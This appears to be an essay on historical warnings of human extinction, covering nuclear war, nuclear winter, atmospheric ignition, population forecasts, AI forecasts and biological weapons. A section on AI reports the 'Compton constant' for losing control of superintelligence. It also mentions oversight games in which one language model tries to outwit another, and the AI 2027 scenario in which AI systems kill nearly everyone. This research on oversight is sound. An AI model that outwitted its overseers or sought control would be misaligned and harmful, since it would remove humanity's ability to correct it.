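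Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) has eleven signatories, including the chemist Linus Pauling, the geneticist Hermann Muller and the physicists Max Born and Joseph Rotblat. Nine had already won Nobel Prizes, and none was a Soviet citizen. The French communist physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie signed only with reservations, which the others printed as footnotes. Where the text asked whether mankind would renounce war, he added "as a means of settling differences between States", which apparently left room for revolutions and wars against colonial rule. Muller insisted that any disarmament be balanced across all weapons, so that giving up the bomb would not leave the West facing larger Soviet armies.

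The signatories distinguished the loss of cities from the end of humanity. If everyone in London, New York and Moscow died, they wrote, the world might recover within a few centuries. They feared something worse because of the fallout from the Bravo test and reports that engineers could now make a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Such a bomb would yield about 37 megatons, more than twice as much as Bravo but less than the Soviet bomb of 1961. They wrote that nobody knew how far lethal particles might spread, but that "the best authorities are unanimous" that a war with hydrogen bombs might quite possibly end the human race.

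The claim is carefully hedged, which makes the unanimity less impressive. Experts who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and at 60 per cent could all agree that it might quite possibly happen. The signatories did not estimate how many bombs it would take. They also wrote that the men who knew most were the gloomiest, yet Arnold, who had done one of the few published calculations, thought that even a weapon designed to kill everyone would leave survivors. The signatories had newer evidence, because Arnold wrote before the Bravo test, but it concerned how far fallout travels rather than how much of it a war would produce. By the end of the manifesto they have nearly dropped the hedge, and they tell readers to choose between putting an end to the human race and renouncing war.

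The Russell–Einstein Manifesto rejected as illusory the common hope that governments could ban the new weapons and go on fighting with the old ones. The signatories expected both sides to start making hydrogen bombs as soon as war broke out, whatever they had promised in peacetime, because either side would win if it alone had them and each would fear that the other was making them. The signatories still welcomed an agreement to give up nuclear weapons, provided that each side believed the other had kept it, because this would reduce tension and the fear of a surprise attack. But they thought that only abolishing war would remove the danger, and that this would require unwelcome limits on national sovereignty.

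A month earlier, von Neumann had doubted that people would ever abolish war. The signatories claimed only that the alternative was too dangerous to accept, not that people would abolish war.

In arguing against a ban, the signatories assumed that wartime governments break every promise that denies them an advantage. The Second World War offers some evidence against this, since Germany and Britain both held large stocks of poison gas and neither used it on the battlefield against the other. Each expected the other to retaliate, and gas would not have decided the war. Hydrogen bombs might decide a war, so the signatories had more reason to expect cheating. But the example shows that a promise can hold in war when both sides can punish whoever breaks it. Governments that kept some bombs might therefore be more likely to honor a promise not to use them than disarmed governments would be to honor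 a promise not to build them.

The signatories asked scientists to meet and assess the danger. Russell addressed a preliminary meeting in London that August, with a Soviet delegation present. The first full conference followed in July 1957 at the summer retreat of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Seven of the 22 participants were American and three were Soviet. Others came from countries including Japan, China and Poland. The participants set up working groups on radiation, arms control and the responsibilities of scientists. Russell cared less about the groups' conclusions than about the fact that eminent people from both blocs had met unofficially and had not come to bargain.

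McMaster University credits the Pugwash conferences with a crucial role in negotiating the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista (1999) argues that such contacts changed Soviet policy on testing and missile defence, because Soviet scientists took home arguments they could put to their leaders. It is hard to say how much difference the contacts made, because governments had been negotiating about tests since 1958 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave the American and Soviet leaders a strong reason to finish. Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The conferences helped with the partial measures that the manifesto's signatories had treated as a first step, but the abolition of war is no closer.

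### Kahn's case for survival

Herman Kahn was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he objected to the belief that a nuclear war would simply be the end, which gave people no reason to compare possible wars or prepare for them. He described a range of outcomes as tragic but distinguishable. A war that killed 2 million Americans might set the economy back by a year, one that killed 20 million by ten years, and one that killed 160 million, out of about 180 million, by a century. A government that could limit the deaths to 20 million instead of 160 million would save 140 million lives.

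Kahn argued that the United States could recover from a thermonuclear war. He divided it into an "A country" of the 50 to 100 largest metropolitan areas and a "B country" of smaller towns and farmland. He thought the B country could survive the loss of the A country and had enough skills and industry to rebuild it in about ten years. Radiation would shorten lives and cause birth defects for generations, but he estimated that most survivors would still live normal and even happy lives. He proposed grading food by contamination and giving the worse grades to people over 40 or 50, who would probably die of something else before a cancer had time to develop.

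Kahn was right to compare possible wars, because if a war could kill 2 million people or 160 million, shelters and evacuation plans might matter a great deal. His forecast of recovery is much less secure. Kahn assessed each kind of loss separately, but a real war would inflict all of them at once. Farmers in his B country would need fuel, fertiliser, spare parts and working banks, many of which came from the cities that had just burned. He admitted that his studies might have left out something important, and they did omit the effects of smoke from burning cities.

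Kahn was mainly asking whether the United States would survive as a country, so his argument bears on extinction only indirectly. If tens of millions of people would survive even in the country under attack, blast and fallout do not threaten humanity with extinction. He accepted that this might change and used an imaginary device to explain how.

### The doomsday machine

Kahn imagined that for about $10 billion the United States could build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Engineers would bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer linked to sensors all over the country. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, the computer would set off the device. Brown had asked whether anyone would really carry out the threat made by Szilard's blackmailer. That question doesn't apply to Kahn's machine, because once it is running nobody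 has to decide to set it off.

Kahn judged the machine by six properties he wanted in any deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable (the enemy cannot stop the retaliation), persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The machine does extremely well on the first four. Nothing is more frightening, the enemy cannot stop it from working, even a foolish leader can understand the threat, and $10 billion was less than a quarter of the annual defence budget. Kahn also supposed that engineers could make accidents very unlikely. Time reported that the physicist W. H. Clark thought America and Russia could already build weapons that came close to the machine, and that the low cost was the disturbing part.

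The doomsday machine fails on controllability. Kahn wrote that a deterrent may fail for reasons nobody foresaw, so its owner must also consider what happens if it does. If the doomsday machine fails to deter, it kills everyone automatically, and nobody can limit the damage or change their mind. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary nuclear war would kill 200 million people, while the machine would kill the 3 billion then alive. To save lives on average, the machine would have to make war more than 15 times less likely. If the future generations who would never be born also count, the reduction would have to be far larger, and perhaps only eliminating the risk of war would be enough.

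Kahn reported that nearly everyone to whom he described the machine rejected it. He thought this left them with an awkward question, which was how many lives a government may risk to deter an attack if 3 billion is too many. He guessed that Western leaders would reluctantly accept one or two hundred million. Existing arsenals differed from the machine in degree, and the difference would shrink as they became faster and more automatic.

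The Soviet Union later built a partial version of such a machine, called Perimeter. It came into service in 1985 and could pass on the order to launch missiles if an attack had killed the leadership. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. The designers apparently shared Kahn's objection. Perimeter would also have launched ordinary missiles at an enemy rather than killing everyone.

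### Smoke and nuclear winter

Russell, Arnold and Kahn all discussed radiation, but none of them considered how smoke from burning cities would affect the atmosphere. Paul Crutzen and John Birks raised the problem in 1982, in *The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War*. Fires in cities, forests and oil stores would produce black soot. Sunlight would heat the soot and lift it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. There it could block sunlight for years, cooling the ground and causing harvests to fail even in countries that no bomb had hit.

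Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues (1983) modelled this in *Nuclear Winter*. They found that after a war of several thousand megatons, temperatures in continental interiors could fall to between −15 and −25°C, even in summer. In *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War*, a group of biologists led by Paul Ehrlich (1983) added that they could not exclude human extinction. Russell had made a similarly hedged claim, but about a different cause.

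The early model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over dry land, without winds to move heat or oceans to supply it. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider (1986) used a three-dimensional model in *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* and found much milder cooling. They judged the apocalyptic conclusions vanishingly unlikely. Alan Robock and colleagues revived the more serious estimates in *Nuclear Winter Revisited* (2007), using a modern climate model that included the oceans. They assumed a war between the United States and Russia would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the model, global temperatures fell by 7 to 8°C and were still about 4°C below normal after ten years.

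Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) extended the calculation to food supplies in *Global Food Insecurity and Famine*. They estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. These are the highest estimates in the recent literature, and even under the higher one, over a billion people would survive. Countries such as Australia could still grow enough grain to feed themselves if they kept their supplies of fuel and fertiliser and did not have to feed large numbers of refugees.

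Scientists still disagree about the amount of soot. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018) at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated a burning city and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. They estimated that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would hardly affect the climate. Robock's group replied that Reisner's team had chosen an area with too little to burn. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a committee of the US National Academies (2025) found large gaps in what scientists know at every step, from the targets and the fuel in modern cities to how high the smoke would rise. More computing power would not fill all of these gaps, because the effects depend partly on which targets commanders choose.

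Russell was therefore right that a war could kill most people in countries far from the fighting, though mainly for a reason he had not thought of. The recent work gives little support to his claim that such a war might kill everyone. Climate models cannot predict whether the survivors would rebuild.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Fallout and soot depend on how many bombs people use and where. One other danger depended only on physics, and the bomb's designers calculated the risk before taking it. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes Edward Teller's worry in 1942 that a fission bomb might get hot enough to make nitrogen in the air fuse. If the reaction released enough heat to ignite the air around it, it would spread around the planet.

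Arthur Compton, who directed part of the wartime bomb project, took the suggestion very seriously. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as calling it "the ultimate catastrophe" and saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to take the chance. Teller gave the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes a 1991 interview in which Bethe said Konopinski had shown that ignition was "incredibly impossible". The project went on to explode the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945.

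Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in August 1946, in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. For the fire to spread, the reacting nitrogen must release energy faster than the hot gas loses it as radiation. They compared the two rates over a range of temperatures and found that the losses were always greater. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6. They found this disquieting, although they had deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts very readily. Only a bomb far larger than any under consideration could heat enough air to such temperatures, and even then the air would lose additional energy through Compton scattering. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended further work because the argument was complex and the experimental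 evidence poor.

The report contains no probability. The famous figure of three in a million comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, after interviewing Compton. She wrote that he had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton wrote instead that he had demanded a firm conclusion that the bomb could not ignite the air or the sea, and he did not mention any acceptable chance. Bethe's "incredibly impossible" also fits badly with a calculated risk just under the limit. Buck may have misunderstood an offhand illustration, or Compton may have embellished the story over time.

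Later writers disagree on the number. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives it as one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives the figure as 3 in 100,000, about 90 times higher.

A figure as low as three in a million could hardly have come from the physics alone. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain why in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When a calculation shows that a disaster is impossible, the remaining risk lies mostly in the chance that the calculation is wrong. If there was one chance in a thousand that Konopinski had made a serious mistake, and one in a hundred that the air would ignite if he had, the risk from such a mistake was one in 100,000, already above Compton's supposed limit. Such mistakes do happen, as Bravo's unexpected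 yield showed. The limit was also less cautious than it sounds. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million amounts to an expected loss of some 7,000 lives, not counting future generations.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who wrote *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* with three colleagues, wants AI developers to follow Compton's example. He and his colleagues define the "Compton constant" as the probability that humanity loses control of an all-powerful AI. Tegmark told The Guardian that companies building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at everything, should calculate this probability rather than say that they feel good about it. He thinks that if several companies arrived at a similar figure, governments would find the political will to agree on safety rules. He himself put the probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential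 threat at 90 per cent.

Engels and colleagues point out that American regulators already set such limits for other technologies. A nuclear reactor, for example, must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Engineers can estimate that chance because they know how the parts of a reactor fail. Konopinski knew what air is made of and roughly how hot a bomb would be. Nobody has a comparable theory of a machine that does not exist yet, so Tegmark's group had to extrapolate from games in which one present-day language model tried to outwit another. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

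Asking for the calculation may still be useful, because a company would have to write down its assumptions and let others criticize them. But the companies would be calculating whether to stop their most valuable project, and small changes in the assumptions could change the answer a lot. Compton's physicists were able to give him something close to proof that the air would not burn, while an AI developer who asked for similar proof today would get an estimate that depended mostly on who made it.

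## Warnings that named a date: Snow, von Foerster and Platt

Russell and Szilard described what hydrogen bombs might do but not when, so it is hard to judge whether their warnings were right. In the 1960s other scientists gave dates. C. P. Snow predicted in December 1960 that nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. A month earlier, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. In 1969 John Platt warned that the crises of the next decade might kill everyone.

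### Snow's ten years

Snow had trained as a chemist, made his name as a novelist and recently left the British civil service after twenty years. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, an address to American scientists, he rejected the view that scientists only make tools and may leave politicians to decide how to use them. He thought scientists knew certain facts about the bomb more directly than any politician could, and had a duty to state those facts even if doing so made them unpopular at home.

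Snow noted that plutonium is relatively easy to make. Physicists could work out how many scientists and engineers a state needs to equip itself with nuclear weapons, and Snow concluded that a dozen or more states could do it in about six years. He added that even well-informed people tend to overestimate such periods. He also argued that, by the laws of chance, if enough states make enough weapons, some will blow up through accident, folly or madness.

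Snow told his audience that the great powers could accept limits on nuclear arms, beginning with an agreement to stop testing. He called this a finite risk, because the limits might not make them perfectly secure. If they did not accept limits, he said it was certain that China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and that some of those bombs would go off within ten.

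Snow's ten years ended in December 1970. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, well inside his limit, and Israel had probably built a few, but the other new nuclear states he expected had not appeared. Nobody had exploded a nuclear weapon in that time except in a test. His forecast applied only if there was no agreement on testing, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all but underground tests. But that treaty did not limit the number of weapons, and the American and Soviet stockpiles together nearly doubled during the decade. Most of the danger behind his forecast remained, so it seems fair to count his certainty of an explosion as a mistake.

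Snow went wrong partly by assuming that states able to build a bomb would build one. Canada, Sweden and West Germany all had the skills and chose not to. His argument from chance also gave no figure for the risk of an accident. A rare accident will happen eventually if people keep running the same risk, but how soon depends on how rare it is. Suppose 30,000 weapons exist for ten years. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding by accident in a year, the chance of at least one explosion in the decade is about 95 per cent. If the figure is 1 in 10 million, the chance is about 3 per cent.

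The true risk was probably not negligible. Four weeks after Snow spoke, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. This supports Snow's worry about accidents, but the size of the risk was still unknown, so he had no basis for saying that an explosion was certain by a particular date.

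### A date for infinity

Von Foerster's forecast looked much more scientific. He published it in *Science* on 4 November 1960 with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, his colleagues in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Biologists who modelled populations usually assumed that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly at first, then compete for food, and their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that humans are different because they can communicate. They thought a larger population could form a more effective coalition against nature and improve its living conditions, so it might grow at a faster rate than a small one.

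In ordinary exponential growth, the population N grows by a fixed percentage each year. The equation is dN/dt = rN, where dN/dt is the number of people added per year and r is the growth rate, and the population always takes the same time to double. Von Foerster's idea was that the growth rate itself rises with the population. In the simplest case it is proportional to N, so r = kN and

dN/dt = kN²

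A population twice as large then adds four times as many people each year. Under this equation, 1/N falls by the same amount, k, every year, so it must reach zero at some date t₀, when N becomes infinite. The solution is a hyperbola, N = 1/(k(t₀ − t)). Each doubling takes half of the time remaining before t₀, so an unlimited number of doublings fit into a limited number of years.

The team collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve of this general type that fitted them best. They found

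N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. The estimates typically differed from it by about 7 per cent. The decimal date 2026.87 is 13 November, which falls on a Friday in 2026 and was also von Foerster's birthday. The team gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the choice of day was a joke.

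For 1960, the number of years left is 66.87. Raising this to the power 0.99 gives about 64, and dividing 179 billion by 64 gives 2.8 billion people, close to the true figure of 3 billion. For 2020, with 6.87 years left, the formula gives about 27 billion, more than three times the actual population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population, UN estimates (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
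| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For more than thirty years the forecast looked accurate, or even too cautious. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms notes that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. Current estimates put that year's population nearly level with the prediction, with both at a little over 5.6 billion.

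But the growth rate had stopped following the formula long before. World population grew by about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, faster than the formula predicted, and the rate then began to fall. The formula had it rising to 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 14 per cent in 2020. Actual growth dropped below the predicted rate in the late 1970s, but the extra people born earlier kept the total above the predicted population for about another fifteen years. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the formula still worked long after its central assumption had failed.

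The trend broke because people had fewer children. The average woman had about five in the early 1960s and has a little over two now. Contraception became easier to get, more girls went to school, more families lived in cities, and parents could expect their children to survive. Von Foerster and his colleagues had treated the growth rate as a rough measure of living standards, so they expected it to rise as people became better off. Better living conditions lowered death rates, but eventually lowered birth rates more.

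In *1960*, Alexander (2019) explains the long acceleration as a feedback loop in which more people produced more technology, which allowed the population to grow faster. In his account, the slowdown in population growth broke the loop, but AI might revive it by turning money into researchers.

### What the authors meant, and how readers took it

The team claimed only that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They knew that the formula fails if extended too far. It implies that the population was a single person, "Adam", about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

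Their serious purpose was to address a dispute about population control. Optimists thought that technology would always feed everyone, while pessimists expected hunger and the exhaustion of natural resources. The team sided with the optimists on food, because population had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions. They concluded that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". To prevent this, they wanted societies to hold their populations at a chosen level with a control mechanism called a "peoplo-stat". In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They mentioned proposals to tax large families and to send people into space without letting them return.

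The birth rate has since fallen by roughly half. China used coercion to lower its rate, but in most countries couples chose to have fewer children. Von Foerster's team had picked a sensible goal but overestimated how hard it would be to reach. They had thought a working control on population would be extraordinarily difficult to set up.

Journalists paid more attention to the date than to the argument. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced von Foerster as the latest person to predict human extinction, and distinguished him from a mystic only by his equations. The headline of Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) omitted the condition that growth continue. Robertson, Bond and colleagues, in *Doomsday* (1961), debated the paper in the letters pages of *Science* the following March, and von Foerster's team replied.

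Readers in 1960 could have found a fatal problem in the formula without new data. A population cannot grow faster than its birth rate, and even countries with very large families rarely have more than about 50 births a year per 1,000 people. That caps natural growth at around 5 per cent a year. The growth rate predicted by the formula passes 5 per cent in about 2007, so the formula had to fail by then even if nobody died.

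The team's confidence rested partly on a misleading comparison. They wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30, and that they themselves were extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. That percentage is correct for time, since 68 years is a small addition to nearly two thousand, but the extrapolation in population was far larger. On their curve, the number of people doubled about five times between the time of Christ and 1960, and would have to double infinitely many times in the next 66 years. Their margin of five and a half years covered only the scatter of the old estimates around the curve, not the chance that the population would stop following it.

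### Platt's half-life

Platt, an American biophysicist, expected the danger to peak and then pass. In a passage that the theologian Kenneth Cauthen reprints in *Christian Biopolitics*, Platt compares humanity to a rocket at take-off. The engines shake every part of the ship and may blow it up, but if it survives the launch it can fly on for a long time. Platt had argued something similar four years earlier in *The Step to Man* (1965), where he suggested that the recent rush of change might be converging on a single transformation to a new kind of life.

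In his November 1969 essay *What We Must Do*, Platt ranked the world's problems by how much harm they would do and how soon. He put nuclear war first because it could kill everyone within a few years, and ranked dangers such as famine and ecological damage below it. He called for scientists to organise as they had in the Second World War, when small teams greatly improved the hunt for submarines. He wanted new research centres on the scale of Los Alamos, working full time on peacekeeping, food, contraception and conflict management.

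Platt thought ten years might be enough because social inventions can spread quickly. The Test-Ban Treaty and the "hot line", a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, had each taken ten years or less from proposal to use. On his list of major social innovations since 1940, more than half had been adopted or had widespread effects in under twelve years. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the list includes only inventions that succeeded and leaves out the peace plans and reforms that people proposed in the same years but never adopted.

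The best-known number linked to Platt is a half-life for humanity, the period over which its chance of survival falls to 50 per cent. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Mankind's Survival Prospects*, Daniel Moynihan, President Nixon's adviser on urban affairs, discussed this figure at a meeting in Brussels in October 1969. He said that Szilard had once estimated it at 10 to 20 years, and that Platt would argue things had got worse. Moynihan put the half-life at five to ten years or less and the chance of living until 1980 at perhaps below 50 per cent. He was apparently passing on Platt's view, although the news agency attributed the figures to Moynihan.

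If the risk is the same every year, a half-life of H years means a yearly risk of 1 − (1/2)^(1/H), because the chance of surviving one year, raised to the power H, must equal one half.

| Half-life | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 1970–1979 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12.9% | 25% |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 50% |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 71% |

Constant risk is a simplifying assumption. The cryptographer Martin Hellman uses it in his study of nuclear deterrence, but he estimates that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10 per cent of the total risk in the 66 years from 1955. Platt's rocket comparison also implies a changing risk, since he hoped the risk would fall sharply once humanity got through the take-off. It would therefore be unfair to apply his half-life all the way to 2026, although a steady half-life of ten years would have left humanity only about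 a 2 per cent chance of surviving until then.

The fair test of Platt's estimate is the decade he was worried about, which humanity survived. That doesn't prove him wrong, because he gave survival a chance of 25 to 50 per cent. Snow was proved wrong because he had presented his prediction as a certainty. Still, an optimist who had put the chance of survival at 99 per cent would deserve two to four times as much credit as Platt. The larger problem is that neither Szilard's figure nor Platt's shorter one came from a published calculation. The term "half-life", borrowed from the physics of radioactive decay, made a personal judgment sound like a measurement.

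### AI forecasts and when to trust a curve

Some forecasts about AI rest on measurements. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people an hour, its time horizon is one hour. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the time horizon at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

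The forecast depends heavily on which years one fits. METR found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, would require 3.4 doublings, which is 10 months at the faster rate and 22 months at the slower one. Hyperbolic growth would produce shrinking doubling times, but a single speed-up around 2024 would look much the same over so short a period.

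METR measures what models can do and does not predict a catastrophe. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, gives dates for one. They described AI systems that match the best programmers by March 2027, speed up AI research and far surpass humans by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, the systems kill nearly everyone by 2030. The group presented the scenario as plausible rather than certain.

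Their forecast gave considerable weight to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes about 4, and infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total, so the curve also reaches infinity on a particular date. The group did not expect infinitely long tasks. They argued that going from one-year to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks, and they needed the curve only up to the point where AI could replace programmers.

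In February 2026 the group, by then called the AI Futures Project, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of its other predictions were roughly on schedule. At that pace, the milestone for programmers would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in about March 2028. The group was assessing its own predictions, but it published a result that counted against them. Snow and Platt left no similar account. However, the grades cover only the period before the disaster, which depends on what happens after AI begins to speed up its own development.

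Von Foerster's failure suggests that such curves should be judged by separate evidence for their mechanism, as well as by their fit to past data. He proposed that prosperity makes populations grow faster, but tested this only by how well his curve fitted past population figures. Forecasters of AI know more about their mechanism, since developers have repeatedly improved their models by using more computing power and better training methods. But forecasters still can't say how much each further increase will add to the length of task a model can manage.

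People can understand a mechanism well and still badly misjudge the size of its effect. In his Brussels speech, Moynihan correctly said that carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, but he thought a 25 per cent increase might raise the temperature by 7°F. Climate scientists now expect such an increase to cause closer to 2°F of warming.

A forecaster should also look for limits before the curve reaches them. Limits on human birth rates set a latest date by which von Foerster's formula had to fail. AI developers cannot increase their spending faster than the economy grows for long, and chips and electricity take time to supply. But these limits apply to the resources used to make the models, and better methods can get more out of the same computing power, so nobody can use them to work out a latest date by which the time horizon must stop rising.

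A match with new data can make people trust a fitted curve too soon. World population kept up with von Foerster's formula for more than thirty years after he published it. AI models have likewise beaten the first trend METR published, in 2025, in which the time horizon doubled about every seven months. The population growth rate showed the slowdown well before the total did, so the doubling time is the figure to watch in AI as well. That figure has become harder to measure, because METR considers its present tasks unreliable for horizons above 16 hours, and the best models reached that range in early 2026.

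## Lederberg's warning about biological weapons

In November 1969, the same month Platt published his ranking of the world's dangers, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg told a conference that biological warfare had put the future of human life "in serious peril". Lederberg had won a Nobel Prize in 1958 for work on the genetics of bacteria. He said his pride in its medical benefits turned to ashes when he saw the same science applied to weapons that spread disease. The United States had been developing such weapons for 25 years and had not ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids their use in war.

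Lederberg had argued for international control for several years, partly in newspaper columns. *A Treaty Proposal On Germ Warfare* (1966) appeared in the *Washington Post* five days after a group of scientists released a petition to President Johnson about chemical and biological weapons. He made the full case in *Biological Warfare and the Extinction of Man* (1969), his testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee on 2 December.

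### Why a great power should give them up

Lederberg began by contrasting biological weapons with nuclear weapons, which require the most advanced industry. Only a few large states therefore had nuclear weapons, and he thought this had made the balance of power more stable. "Germ power will work just the other way," he told the subcommittee. In *Biological Warfare*, an address to disarmament negotiators in Geneva in August 1970, he pointed out that a small laboratory had just assembled a gene on a tiny budget by military standards. He warned that once the great powers had made disease into a reliable weapon, small states and insurgent groups could copy it cheaply.

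They could copy it because secrets leak. Lederberg expected important discoveries to reach hostile hands within ten years at most. Staff change jobs, rival military services leak results to win larger budgets, and enemies capture equipment, as North Korea had done when it seized the American spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968. Von Neumann had thought that military secrecy lasts perhaps five years, and argued from this that banning dangerous research would fail. Lederberg drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise, that a great power should not discover new weapons because other countries will eventually learn whatever it discovers.

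The research could also release disease by accident. Lederberg respected the safety engineers at the American and British laboratories, but disease organisms had escaped from time to time. Large-scale production and open-air tests would be harder to contain, and officials kept them even more secret. The public had little by which to judge the military's competence except an incident in Skull Valley, Utah, where thousands of sheep died in 1968 after the Army tested nerve gas nearby. Nobody could rule out that an escape would start a worldwide epidemic.

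Biological weapons offered a nuclear power very little in return for these risks. Engineers can calculate a bomb's damage from the energy it releases, but nobody can test an epidemic without exposing a large population to it. The United States also did not need biological weapons to deter a biological attack, since it had nuclear missiles. Lederberg asked mockingly whether an attack with one strain of anthrax would require a reply with the same strain. He told the subcommittee that continuing to develop biological weapons was like making "hydrogen bombs available at the supermarket", and that the nuclear powers had nothing to lose by renouncing the use of biological weapons in war.

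It is not obvious why a small state would want such unpredictable weapons. Lederberg answered that a desperate leader might accept the risk, and that blackmailers could use a weapon no rational army would fire. This is plausible, but he underestimated how hard the weapons are to make. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and several trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons and failed. When the cult killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, it used nerve gas, a chemical weapon.

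Despite the title of his testimony, Lederberg never explained how biological warfare would kill everyone. His historical example was the Black Death, which he blamed on a Tatar army that threw infected corpses into a Genoese town in the Crimea. He put the death toll at about a third of Europe's population, which means most people survived. In Geneva he conceded that the plague would almost surely have reached Europe anyway. He also expected molecular genetics to produce agents against which "no reasonable defense" was possible, and an engineered disease might be worse than any natural one. His evidence supported a fear of worldwide catastrophe, but only this conjecture about future science pointed to extinction.

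### How much the warning influenced Nixon

On 25 November 1969, a week after Lederberg's conference speech and a week before his testimony, President Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks, and would limit its research to defence. Nixon said biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He added that mankind already carried in its hands too many of the seeds of its own destruction. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons made by living things.

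This sounds like Lederberg, but his best-known statements probably came too late to have any effect. The National Security Council met to discuss the question on the day he addressed the conference, after a review of about six months. His earlier columns may have helped shape opinion in Washington.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, was privately making much the same argument to the government that Lederberg was making in public. In an interview, Statecraft's *how to ban biological weapons*, he recalls realising, while working at the government's arms control agency in 1963, that the United States should not want a "super cheap strategic weapon" to exist. He compared it to hydrogen bombs at a dollar apiece. Lederberg (1968) told Meselson in a letter that he was referring a senator to him as the better authority on the history of attempts to control biological weapons. In 1969 Meselson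 wrote a private paper on the Geneva Protocol for Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, who told him that the president had read it.

The government's review gave a simpler explanation, that biological weapons offered the United States no compelling military advantage. But the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker writes in *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, that the American programme had finally begun to succeed after 25 years. Tucker discusses other motives, including fear that cheap weapons would spread and criticism of the American military's use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. He also suggests that the announcement wrongly signalled to other countries that the weapons had little military value.

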